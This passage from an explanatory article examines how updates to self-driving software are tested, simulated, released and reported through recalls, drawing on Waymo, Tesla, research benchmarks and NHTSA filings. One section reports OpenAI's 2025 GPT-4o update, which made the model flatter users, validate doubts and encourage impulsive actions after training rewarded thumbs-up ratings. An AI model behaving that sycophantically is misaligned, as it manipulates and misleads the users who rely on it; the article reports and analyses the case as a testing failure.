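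Focal distillation cut negative flips by almost two-thirds with little change in accuracy. But raising β to 20 increased the error rate to 33.55% and the negative flip rate to 6.94%, both worse than with ordinary training. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version gave the lowest negative flip rate, 1.70%, but multiplied the computation needed for every image.

The penalty can also prevent useful changes. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network, ordinary training repaired 9.3% of the images and broke 4.9%. Focal distillation reduced these figures to 6.6% and 2.9%, avoiding about 2 percentage points of breakages but giving up about 2.7 points of repairs. That may be a poor trade for a photo collection, but for a car it depends on which breakages were avoided and which repairs were lost.

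The method helped much less when the new network had to recognise 500 additional kinds of object. Negative flips fell only from 8.05% to 7.37%, or to 7.07% with another measure of the difference between outputs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses this case with training meant to preserve the separation between the original categories as new ones are added.

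Other successors set an explicit limit on regressions or keep the old network available. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that treats an update as optimisation under a maximum negative flip rate, then approximates this with distillation. It also cites methods that run both networks and choose between their answers or combine them. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a method by Schumann and colleagues that interpolates between the old and new weights, which can preserve some of the gains while causing fewer flips.

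A developer of driving software could apply Yan and colleagues' idea by penalising a new version for departing from the old version's plan wherever the old one drove safely. But a car can often brake or steer in several safe ways, whereas an image usually has one correct label, so penalising every difference would discourage harmless changes. Developers would still need a simulator to determine which changes were harmful.

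### From the test suite to the road

The decision to release a version depends on more than passing the suite. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo reviews 12 criteria and fixes its targets before each evaluation, so that managers cannot choose a threshold after seeing the results. Some criteria cover driving, including predicted collisions, traffic rules and improper stops. Others cover processes such as cybersecurity and the handling of known risks. For one criterion, Waymo compares the predicted collision performance of a new release with that of earlier ones.

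At Waymo, a committee of senior leaders turns the results into a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. One failed measure does not normally decide the outcome, but Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to its first driverless service. Waymo has not published its numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how large a regression it would accept.

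A developer can also run the new version silently on cars that the old version is driving. The new version receives the same sensor data and computes its own plans, but those plans don't affect the car, so it can be tested in real traffic without adding risk. Engineers then examine the moments when the two versions disagree. This is a form of open-loop evaluation, so it cannot show what would have happened next if the new version had been driving.

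Simulation can partly fill that gap. Waymo (2020) described replaying recorded drives on a large scale and simulating what its car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. If the simulated car stops for a cyclist on its own, the takeover was unnecessary. If it hits the cyclist, engineers have found a failure without a real collision.

A staged release then puts the new version in control of a small part of the fleet. Waymo can also cap the total mileage and divide it between cities. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, and an update introduces a dangerous fault that appears once every 100,000 miles. If every car received the update, the fault would appear about ten times in the first week. If only 1% of the cars received it, the fault would have about a 10% chance of appearing that week. The small release limits the harm, but a first week without faults is weak evidence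 that the update is safe.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a serious regression got through several kinds of test. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

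The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | Result |
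|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but had no sycophancy test that could block a release. Its safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users. The company had to weigh positive measurements against the experts' vague doubts, and it released the update.

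OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A paired comparison would not have helped if no test case measured flattery. The user trial was a poor substitute because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. A robotaxi company would run a similar risk if it rewarded its cars for quick trips and then judged an update by passengers' ratings. Passengers might prefer a car that pulls out sooner, even if this endangers cyclists, who don't rate the ride.

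OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to try some updates first with volunteers. It also concluded that no launch is small. The rollback was quick because the previous version was still available. A company that restores old driving software also brings back the faults the update had fixed, so it may have to restrict where its cars drive until it has a better version.

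### How many clean encounters are enough?

A dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with crossing cyclists. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it handles *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

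(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, so after 300 clean encounters the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. To show that the car fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 clean ones. If it fails once during the test, they need about 47,000 in total.

The calculation assumes that the test encounters are a fair sample of those on the road. Thirty thousand simulated encounters with cyclists who all ride at the same speed are not a fair sample.

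*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

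Real fleets have failures, so the report also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate or show an improvement:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Actual rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
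| Rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars' death rate really is 20% lower than the human rate, and gives the mileage needed for an 80% chance of showing it. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. These figures treat the human rate as exactly known. Comparing two software versions would take even more driving, because testers would have to estimate both rates. Testers therefore cannot use road mileage to tell whether an ordinary update has made deaths slightly more likely.

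Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected to RAND's assumption of 100 cars in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, the fleet would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how to justify mass use before it begins. Records from a large fleet can show that its cars have been safe, but they aren't available when deciding whether to put that fleet on the road.

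Large fleets have made the less severe outcomes measurable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study which found that, over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower than that of human drivers. By February 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

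But no single software version drove all of those miles. The same paper estimates that Waymo covered about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and groups its software from that period into three versions. An even split would give each version about 39 million miles. That is enough to draw some conclusions about injuries, but only a seventh of the lowest mileage RAND gives for deaths.

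### Do the old version's miles count?

RAND's calculation assumes that the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update could invalidate earlier experience. Strigini agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's evidence falls short even when miles driven before the updates are included, its claim is certainly too strong.

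Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be wasteful if the update changed very little. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much the evidence for an old version's safety could count towards a new version's. They assumed an assessor was 90% confident, before any road testing, that version A was 100 times safer than a human driver. For the other 10%, they made the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

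Under those assumptions, 69 million miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that version A was at least as safe as a human driver. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so the clean record cuts the assessor's doubt roughly in half, from 10% to 5%.

The developers then replace version A with version B. How far B must drive without a death depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse:

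| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Extra miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt that version B is as safe as version A adds many test miles, because A's miles cannot reduce it. Only B's own driving can provide evidence against a new fault in B. At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A needed from the start, because the assessor began with a strong belief about A's safety but has a weaker belief about how B compares with A.

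The type of correction matters to this calculation because developers who retrain a whole network would struggle to justify 99% confidence that it is no worse than before. They could justify that confidence more easily for a gated correction, although Guan and Li's still caused failures in a few scenarios that the original policy had handled safely.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, unchanged software moved from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. They leave software updates to future work, so this ratio does not apply to a retrained car.

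Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo combines tests of a new release with road data from earlier releases, where those data remain "behaviorally relevant", and that how much it relies on each depends on how much the software has changed. They do not explain how Waymo decides which old data are still relevant. *Who Improves the Robot?* proposes a stricter rule, under which developers can reuse safety evidence only while its assumptions hold and must check the safeguards that each change affects. The developers of the stop-sign car might still be able to use a year of safe motorway driving as evidence after updating its behaviour at junctions, but only if they could show that its motorway driving had not changed.

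## What can simulation show about a corrected driver?

After correcting the stop-sign car, developers rebuild its encounter with the cyclist in a simulator and let the new version drive through it, because they can't repeat the original encounter on the road. The result depends on how the simulated road users move and what the simulated cameras show, and simulators differ widely in both.

### Turning one failure into a test

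*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds recorded failures in simulation. Its developers tried it on nuPlan and on Huawei's driver-assistance software. In the nuPlan version, the system uses 3 seconds of recording before a key moment and at least 8 seconds after it. It rebuilds the road and buildings separately from each moving road user, so developers can move, remove or redirect a single vehicle. As the simulated car drives, the system draws what the car's cameras would see from each new position. A learned traffic model generates other ways the surrounding vehicles might have behaved, which can turn one recording into hundreds of tests.

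Developers should first run the old version in the reconstructed scenario. If it no longer fails, the reconstruction has probably lost whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version would be little evidence that the correction worked.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a van doing 15 m/s cuts in 10 m ahead, and the car hits it. The old version took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 4 m/s². The new one brakes just as hard but reacts in 0.5 seconds. If the van holds its speed, the car needs a gap of

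*d* = *ut* + *u*² / (2*b*)

where *u* is the difference in speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate. In the recorded case, the old version needs 10.6 m and the new one 5.6 m. Testers can then vary the gap and the van's speed:

| Van's speed | 5 m gap | 10 m gap | 20 m gap | 30 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | both pass | both pass | both pass | both pass |
| 15 m/s | both fail | fixed (recorded case) | both pass | both pass |
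| 10 m/s | both fail | both fail | fixed | both pass |

The old version fails 5 of the 12 tests and the new one fails 3. In one of the remaining failures, the van is travelling at 15 m/s with a 5 m gap, and the new version hits it at a relative speed of 2.2 m/s instead of 5 m/s. In another, the van is travelling at 10 m/s with the same gap. Even instant braking at 8 m/s² would not prevent that collision, so the test shows little about the correction.

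Testers should also vary what the van does. Suppose the new version reacts sooner because it treats any drift towards the lane marking as the start of a cut-in. If the van drifts but stays in its own lane, the new version brakes hard unnecessarily. The old version passed that test, so this is a negative flip, and no combination of gap and speed in the table would reveal it.

Counting only crashes can also make a worse correction look better. *World Engine* tested several retrained versions of a planner on 288 difficult nuPlan scenes. One version raised the share of scenes without a collision or road departure from 73.7% to 87.2%, but its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. The version that used the full method reached 88.9% with a progress score of 47.7. Each scene lasted only four seconds, so a car that stopped and stayed still could have passed many of them.

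### How the other road users move

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, which can cause false alarms. If the corrected car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may keep to its recorded path and hit the corrected car.

Log replay can also hide a failure. During a road test of Huawei's system, a neighbouring vehicle began to merge and the old version tried to accelerate. The other driver abandoned the lane change to avoid a collision. In a replay of that recording, the other vehicle would turn back every time, so a new version with the same fault would pass.

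Reactive agents respond to the tested car. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes a vehicle approach its preferred speed on an open road and slow down as it gets closer to the vehicle ahead. The formula does not include distraction or misjudged gaps, so it represents only attentive drivers. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, in which vehicles follow this formula but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. A pedestrian would therefore keep walking even if the tested car stopped across the path.

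Learned traffic models can simulate hesitant and aggressive drivers as well as cooperative ones. *World Engine* reports that its model does not yet reproduce all real interactions well, particularly those with pedestrians and cyclists. This seriously limits its use for testing the stop-sign car.

Other vehicles' reactions may matter less when developers only want to rank planners. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark's first version, compared the benchmark's scores with closed-loop results for five types of planner. Replacing replayed vehicles with reactive ones in the closed-loop tests had little effect on the correlation. But an average over many scenes can hide the few in which another driver's reaction decides the outcome, and a corrected failure may have occurred in one of those scenes.

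### What the cameras show

A camera-based policy needs images, unlike the planners in nuPlan's standard simulation. Researchers increasingly produce these images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, partly transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Because each blob has a position in space, a computer can then draw the scene from a viewpoint that no camera recorded.

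*World Engine* reports that its simulated images get worse further from the recorded path, as they did in comma.ai's earlier simulator. If the corrected policy brakes in its lane for the van, the car probably stays close enough to that path for the test to be reliable. If it swerves into the next lane, the policy may be reacting to flaws in the images.

A simulator can produce realistic images without producing realistic traffic. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts comma.ai's openpilot to closed-loop driving and tests it in AlpaSim, a simulator that redraws reconstructed real scenes as the car moves. In those tests, the other road users still replay their recorded movements, so they do not react to the car.

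A learned world model generates new images instead of rendering them from a reconstruction, so it can simulate driving far from the recorded path. But it may also generate an outcome that would not have happened.

### nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

These public benchmarks combine the methods in different ways:

| Test | What the policy receives | How others move | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
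| nuPlan | map and labelled positions | replay or react | drives for 15 seconds with continual feedback |
| NAVSIM, first version | recorded sensor data | replay | makes one 4-second plan |
| NAVSIM, second version | recorded images, then reconstructed ones | vehicles react, pedestrians replay | makes a 4-second plan from each image set |
| Bench2Drive | computer-game-style images from CARLA | react | drives 220 short routes with continual feedback |

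The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scoring, because the policy gets no feedback on its plan. The score is

*collision* × *road* × (5 × *time to collision* + 2 × *comfort* + 5 × *progress*) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road usually scores zero, however far it gets. A safe, comfortable plan that makes only 60% of the possible progress still scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 83%. With no progress, it would score 58%.

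Cao and colleagues designed the second version to test whether a policy can recover from small errors. Before any policy takes the test, they prepare images from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at various distances along the road. The policy plans once from the real images and again from the prepared ones. The final score is

*s* = *s*<sub>1</sub> × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub>

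Here *s*<sub>1</sub> is the score for the first plan and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score from prepared position *i*. The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> add up to 1 and are largest for the positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car, so a failure in a position the car was unlikely to reach barely affects the final score. Suppose the first plan scores 0.95, and the two nearest positions have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The final score is 0.95 × (0.63 + 0.15), or about 0.74.

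Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single plan. It also needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulator. But the comparison was between two simulations, and the planners received accurate positions instead of images, so it does not show whether reconstructed images affect a camera-based policy as real ones would.

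Learned planners have reached about 94 out of 100 on both nuPlan and NAVSIM. On Bench2Drive, the highest driving score that Wang and colleagues collected was 89.15, for SparseDriveV2. That planner completed 70% of its routes without an infraction. Even the planner with a 78% success rate in *MOVER*'s comparison failed more than one route in five, but Bench2Drive deliberately fills its routes with difficult interactions.

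A planner's rank can change between tests. SafeDrive scored 91.6 on NAVSIM, almost level with SparseDriveV2's 92.0, but its Bench2Drive driving score was only 66.77. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to excessive caution, which they argue Bench2Drive penalises more heavily. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because two planners with lower NAVSIM progress scores than SafeDrive outscored it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the Bench2Drive rules that they used records slow driving separately from the driving score. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested SafeDrive only on NAVSIM would have missed a large weakness.

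### World models that imagine safe outcomes

A world model learns what usually follows an action. Recordings of human drivers contain very few crashes, so a model trained only on these recordings has few examples of what happens when a car steers off the road. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that earlier models often ignored a dangerous command and showed the car driving on safely, or generated a scene that lost its structure. In such a simulator, a corrected policy could steer towards a cyclist and appear to miss.

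Yang and colleagues added dangerous driving to the training data. They used 4 million clips from web videos, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA, each 4.9 seconds long. Some of the CARLA clips showed competent driving, and in others the program chose steering angles and speeds at random, which caused collisions and road departures too dangerous to stage on a real road.

They then measured how far the car's path in the generated video differed from the path they had requested. On 540 scenes of ordinary human driving from a Waymo data set that the model had not trained on, the error was 0.86, compared with 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 1.89 for an earlier model, Vista. Real video gave 0.58, so some of the error came from the measurement itself. The researchers had no real video to compare with for dangerous paths, so they asked people to judge the results. The judges preferred ReSim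 both for realism and for how well it followed the command.

A second experiment is closer to choosing between two versions of a policy. The researchers picked 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties, scored the videos. The researchers used whichever plan scored higher.

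| How they chose the plan | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Scoring videos from Vista | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two plans | 66.8 |
| Scoring videos from ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| Scoring videos from ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

The dangerous clips added 4.4 points, but the result was still 20 points short of a perfect choice. A developer using ReSim to compare two versions would therefore often choose the wrong one in scenes like these. ReSim's crashes also come from random steering in a game engine, and its tests do not show that real crashes happen the same way.

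### Tesla's and Waymo's simulators

*A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) transcribes an October 2025 talk in which Elluswamy demonstrated Tesla's learned simulator. The simulator generates video for all eight cameras from past images and the car's actions. Elluswamy showed a year-old failure in which a car had passed too close to a pedestrian. In the simulator, a newer policy moved aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car.

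Elluswamy also showed a recording into which Tesla had inserted a vehicle cutting across the car's path. All the other vehicles moved as before, which he presented as evidence of consistency. Keeping their movements the same helps testers isolate the effect of one change, but real drivers near a sudden cut-in might brake or swerve.

Elluswamy says the simulator can learn from any driving, good or bad. Tesla's fleet probably records more bad driving than public data sets contain, which could reduce the bias that Yang and colleagues found. The talk includes no measurements of this effect or of how often simulated outcomes matched real ones.

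Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version produces both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a different scene in words. For example, they can ask whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. Waymo argues that its model stays realistic on routes where reconstructed scenes become unrealistic, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* makes a similar case for generated video.

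Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Its announcement provides videos but no error rates or comparisons with matched real drives. Such comparisons would be hard to make for rare events, because Waymo has few or no recordings of its cars meeting elephants. Waymo could more easily publish comparisons for common events, such as a cyclist crossing at a stop sign.

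### Searching for failures

A grid tests only the combinations that engineers think of. In adversarial scenario generation, a program searches for the combinations most likely to make the car fail. It might run the cut-in scene repeatedly, changing the van's speed or timing and keeping the changes that reduce the distance between the van and the car. Similarly, as *World Engine*'s traffic model generates the paths of surrounding vehicles, developers can nudge those paths towards near-collisions.

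The search may find failures that would never happen on a real road. If the program can place the van anywhere, it will soon put the van a metre in front of the car, moving at walking pace. No driver could avoid that collision, so a policy that fails the test needs no correction. Retraining on such cases could make the policy too cautious around ordinary vans.

Developers can reduce this problem but not remove it. *World Engine* starts from recorded events, keeps vehicles from overlapping and pulls them towards real lanes. Testers can also ask whether a good driver would have avoided the collision, as Waymo does with its reference model. But if the limits are too strict, the search will return only ordinary traffic and miss the strange events that developers most need to find.

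Researchers can also try to reproduce simulated failures on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this with Apollo, an open-source driving system. The researchers took two tests that had failed in simulation and ran them eight times in total with a real car. Five runs broke the safety requirement. In one of them, the car braked for a hesitating pedestrian dummy, crept forward several times and hit it.

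The search found real weaknesses, although three of the eight runs were safe. The simulator also made one situation look safer than it was. The car passed that test with 5.85 m to spare in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. In another test, the smallest distance ranged from 3 m to 14 m between runs, so a single track run would not have reliably checked the simulator.

### How often simulation matches the road

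Comparing a simulated test with a real one can reveal two kinds of error. False confidence, where the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, can let a dangerous version through. A false alarm, where the car fails in simulation but passes on the road, wastes engineers' time or delays a useful correction.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 compared the two directly or through matched tests. Sensor data or perception was compared in 107 studies, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (a disengagement is when the automated system hands over control or a human takes it). Twelve studies addressed the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

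A learned driver may behave differently in simulation and on the road even when the images look similar. A simulator may reproduce the colour of the van perfectly but show it a tenth of a second late, which could turn a pass into a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs and report both kinds of error. Their review excludes company reports, so developers may have better evidence that they have not published in journals.

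*World Engine* provides some evidence from a production system. On 643 simulated cut-ins, the retrained version of Huawei's software had 45.5% fewer cut-in collisions than the old one. Collisions with moving road users also fell by 13.2% across 10,986 ordinary scenarios. The developers then drove about 200 km in Shanghai with each version. The old version needed one safety-critical intervention and the new one needed none.

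Two hundred kilometres is far too short a distance to establish the developers' conclusion that the improvement transfers to real driving. If the old version needed an intervention every 200 km on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing another 200 km without one. By the same calculation as for the cyclist encounters, 200 km without an intervention is compatible with an average of one every 67 km.

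*Sim2Val* (2025) compares individual events instead. The researchers took junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy, replayed the first 2 seconds of each in simulation and let the policy drive for another 8. Measures such as distance from the lane centre and distance to the nearest road user correlated strongly with the same measures from the real drives. Neither measure is a crash rate, and 10 seconds of ordinary driving is easier to simulate accurately than a near-collision.

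### From fewer simulated failures to a lower real rate

*Sim2Val* also shows how simulation can support an estimate of real performance:

estimate = road average − β × (simulated average for the same events − simulated average for many events)

Suppose a car fails in 2% of a small sample of road events. In simulation, it fails in 1% of the same events but in 1.5% of a much larger and more representative set. The road sample was probably easier than usual, so with β = 1 the estimated failure rate on the road rises by the 0.5-point difference, to 2.5%.

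The method reduces the amount of road data developers need, but they still need some. If simulated results account for half of the variation in real ones, developers need at least half as many real events to reach the same precision. RAND's estimate of 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate to within 20% would fall to 4.4 billion at best.

Simulation is much better at showing whether a known failure has been fixed. If the old version hits the van in the reconstruction and the new version avoids it across plausible variations, the correction works for that event, provided the new version stays in conditions that the simulator models accurately.

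A lower failure count in simulation does not show that the real failure rate is lower, because the count depends on which tests developers chose. In the cut-in grid, failures fell by 40%, from five to three. Suppose that out of 1,000 real cut-ins, two resemble the tests that the update fixed, eight resemble those that both versions fail, and both versions handle the rest without failing. Real failures then fall by only 20%, from ten to eight.

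The total number of failures could even rise. Suppose that for every 1,000 cut-ins, vans drift towards the lane marking and back 500 times, and the new version brakes dangerously in 1% of those cases. That adds five failures, for a total of 13. Developers would discover this in simulation only if they had thought of the drifting van, and they would need records from the road to learn how often it happens. *World Engine* has the same limitation, because it can rebuild only kinds of failure that already appear in its recordings.

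## How are fixes reported, and who checks them?

Under US federal law, a company can release new driving software without first showing a regulator that it works. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale or updates before cars receive them. It acts mainly afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating possible defects and, if necessary, ordering a recall.

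A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA within five working days, even if it has already fixed the defect. It does this in a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least seven times. Every affected car had new software by late December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo did not file the recall until the following year, so it put the defect on public record without changing the cars.

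### What a recall report leaves out

In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven into freeway construction zones. It amended its recall report on 2 July, after installing new software. The table summarises the main entries in the amended report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Part of the form | Waymo's entry |
|---|---|
| Defect | Cars may enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed |
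| Cause | Left blank |
| Chronology | 13 incidents in April and May, and the company meetings that followed |
| Remedy | Software update, installed from 16 June |
| Difference from the old software | Recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows down when the car may be in one |

The form has no field for test results, and the report does not show how many simulated construction zones the old and new versions handled correctly, or whether the new version failed anywhere the old one had succeeded. Guan and Li's paper on gated corrections gives enough figures to calculate a retention rate, but the report does not give enough to calculate one for Waymo's remedy.

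Companies also don't have to state on the form what kind of change they made. Waymo's description would fit retraining a network, adding a rule to its checking layer, or both. The defect entry is similarly ambiguous, attributing the incidents to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. In Lou's terms, the first is wrong intent and the second is wrong perception, and they need different corrections.

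NHTSA's routine follow-up does not fill these gaps. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo to submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, because many never do. But Waymo owns all its cars and had updated every one capable of driverless operation within two weeks, so the reports will show a completed recall whether or not the software works.

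NHTSA can check whether a remedy works by opening a recall query, in which it demands more information from the manufacturer. It opened one into Waymo's school bus recall in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA usually needs a reason to open a query, such as new incidents, so queries tend to begin after a remedy has already failed on the road.

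### Keeping cars away from floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The incident happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the interim remedy limited where and when they could drive. Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. The software that had kept driving through the water stayed in use while Waymo developed a final remedy.

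NHTSA did not accept the interim limits as a complete answer. It replied that Waymo had not described the recall remedy, and it required an amended report. NHTSA was checking only whether the report was complete, so Waymo could satisfy the requirement by describing a remedy without proving that it worked.

The limits may not have been enough even as a temporary measure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect. If a street floods outside the excluded area, the car's software still has to determine whether to stop.

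### A freeway fix that did not hold

The first freeway incidents in Waymo's chronology took place in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

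The original recall report, which NHTSA published in June, gave little detail about the promised software improvements. According to the amended version, Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates it to 29 July in Phoenix. The dates may differ because Waymo started driving on freeways before it offered rides there. By either article's date, all the cars had the remedy before the return.

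The cars then entered closed lanes again. Citing the new recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The earliest happened three months after Waymo had finished installing its remedy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, also told CBS News that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

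This shows that the remedy was inadequate, but not that it had no effect. The chronology lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the new documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has not published how many construction zones its cars passed in each period, so we can't tell whether the rate of incidents per zone changed. The rate fell by more than half if the cars passed twice as many zones in the autumn, and rose by about 70% if they passed half as many.

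The number of cars also overstates the number of separate failures. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so one confusing set of cones can mislead every robotaxi that arrives before someone intervenes. The seven cars in the Bay Area might therefore need only one test case in a regression suite.

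### How many cars did Waymo recall?

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Reports differ on how many vehicles the recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488 for each. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, notes an early report that gave 3,871, but that was the figure for the June recall, which covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls also covered the sixth generation.

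| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | State of the correction when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, April | 3,791 | Limits on places and weather; final remedy in development |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted; software installed later that month |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended; remedy in development |
| Traffic directed by hand, November | 4,488 | Software already installed |

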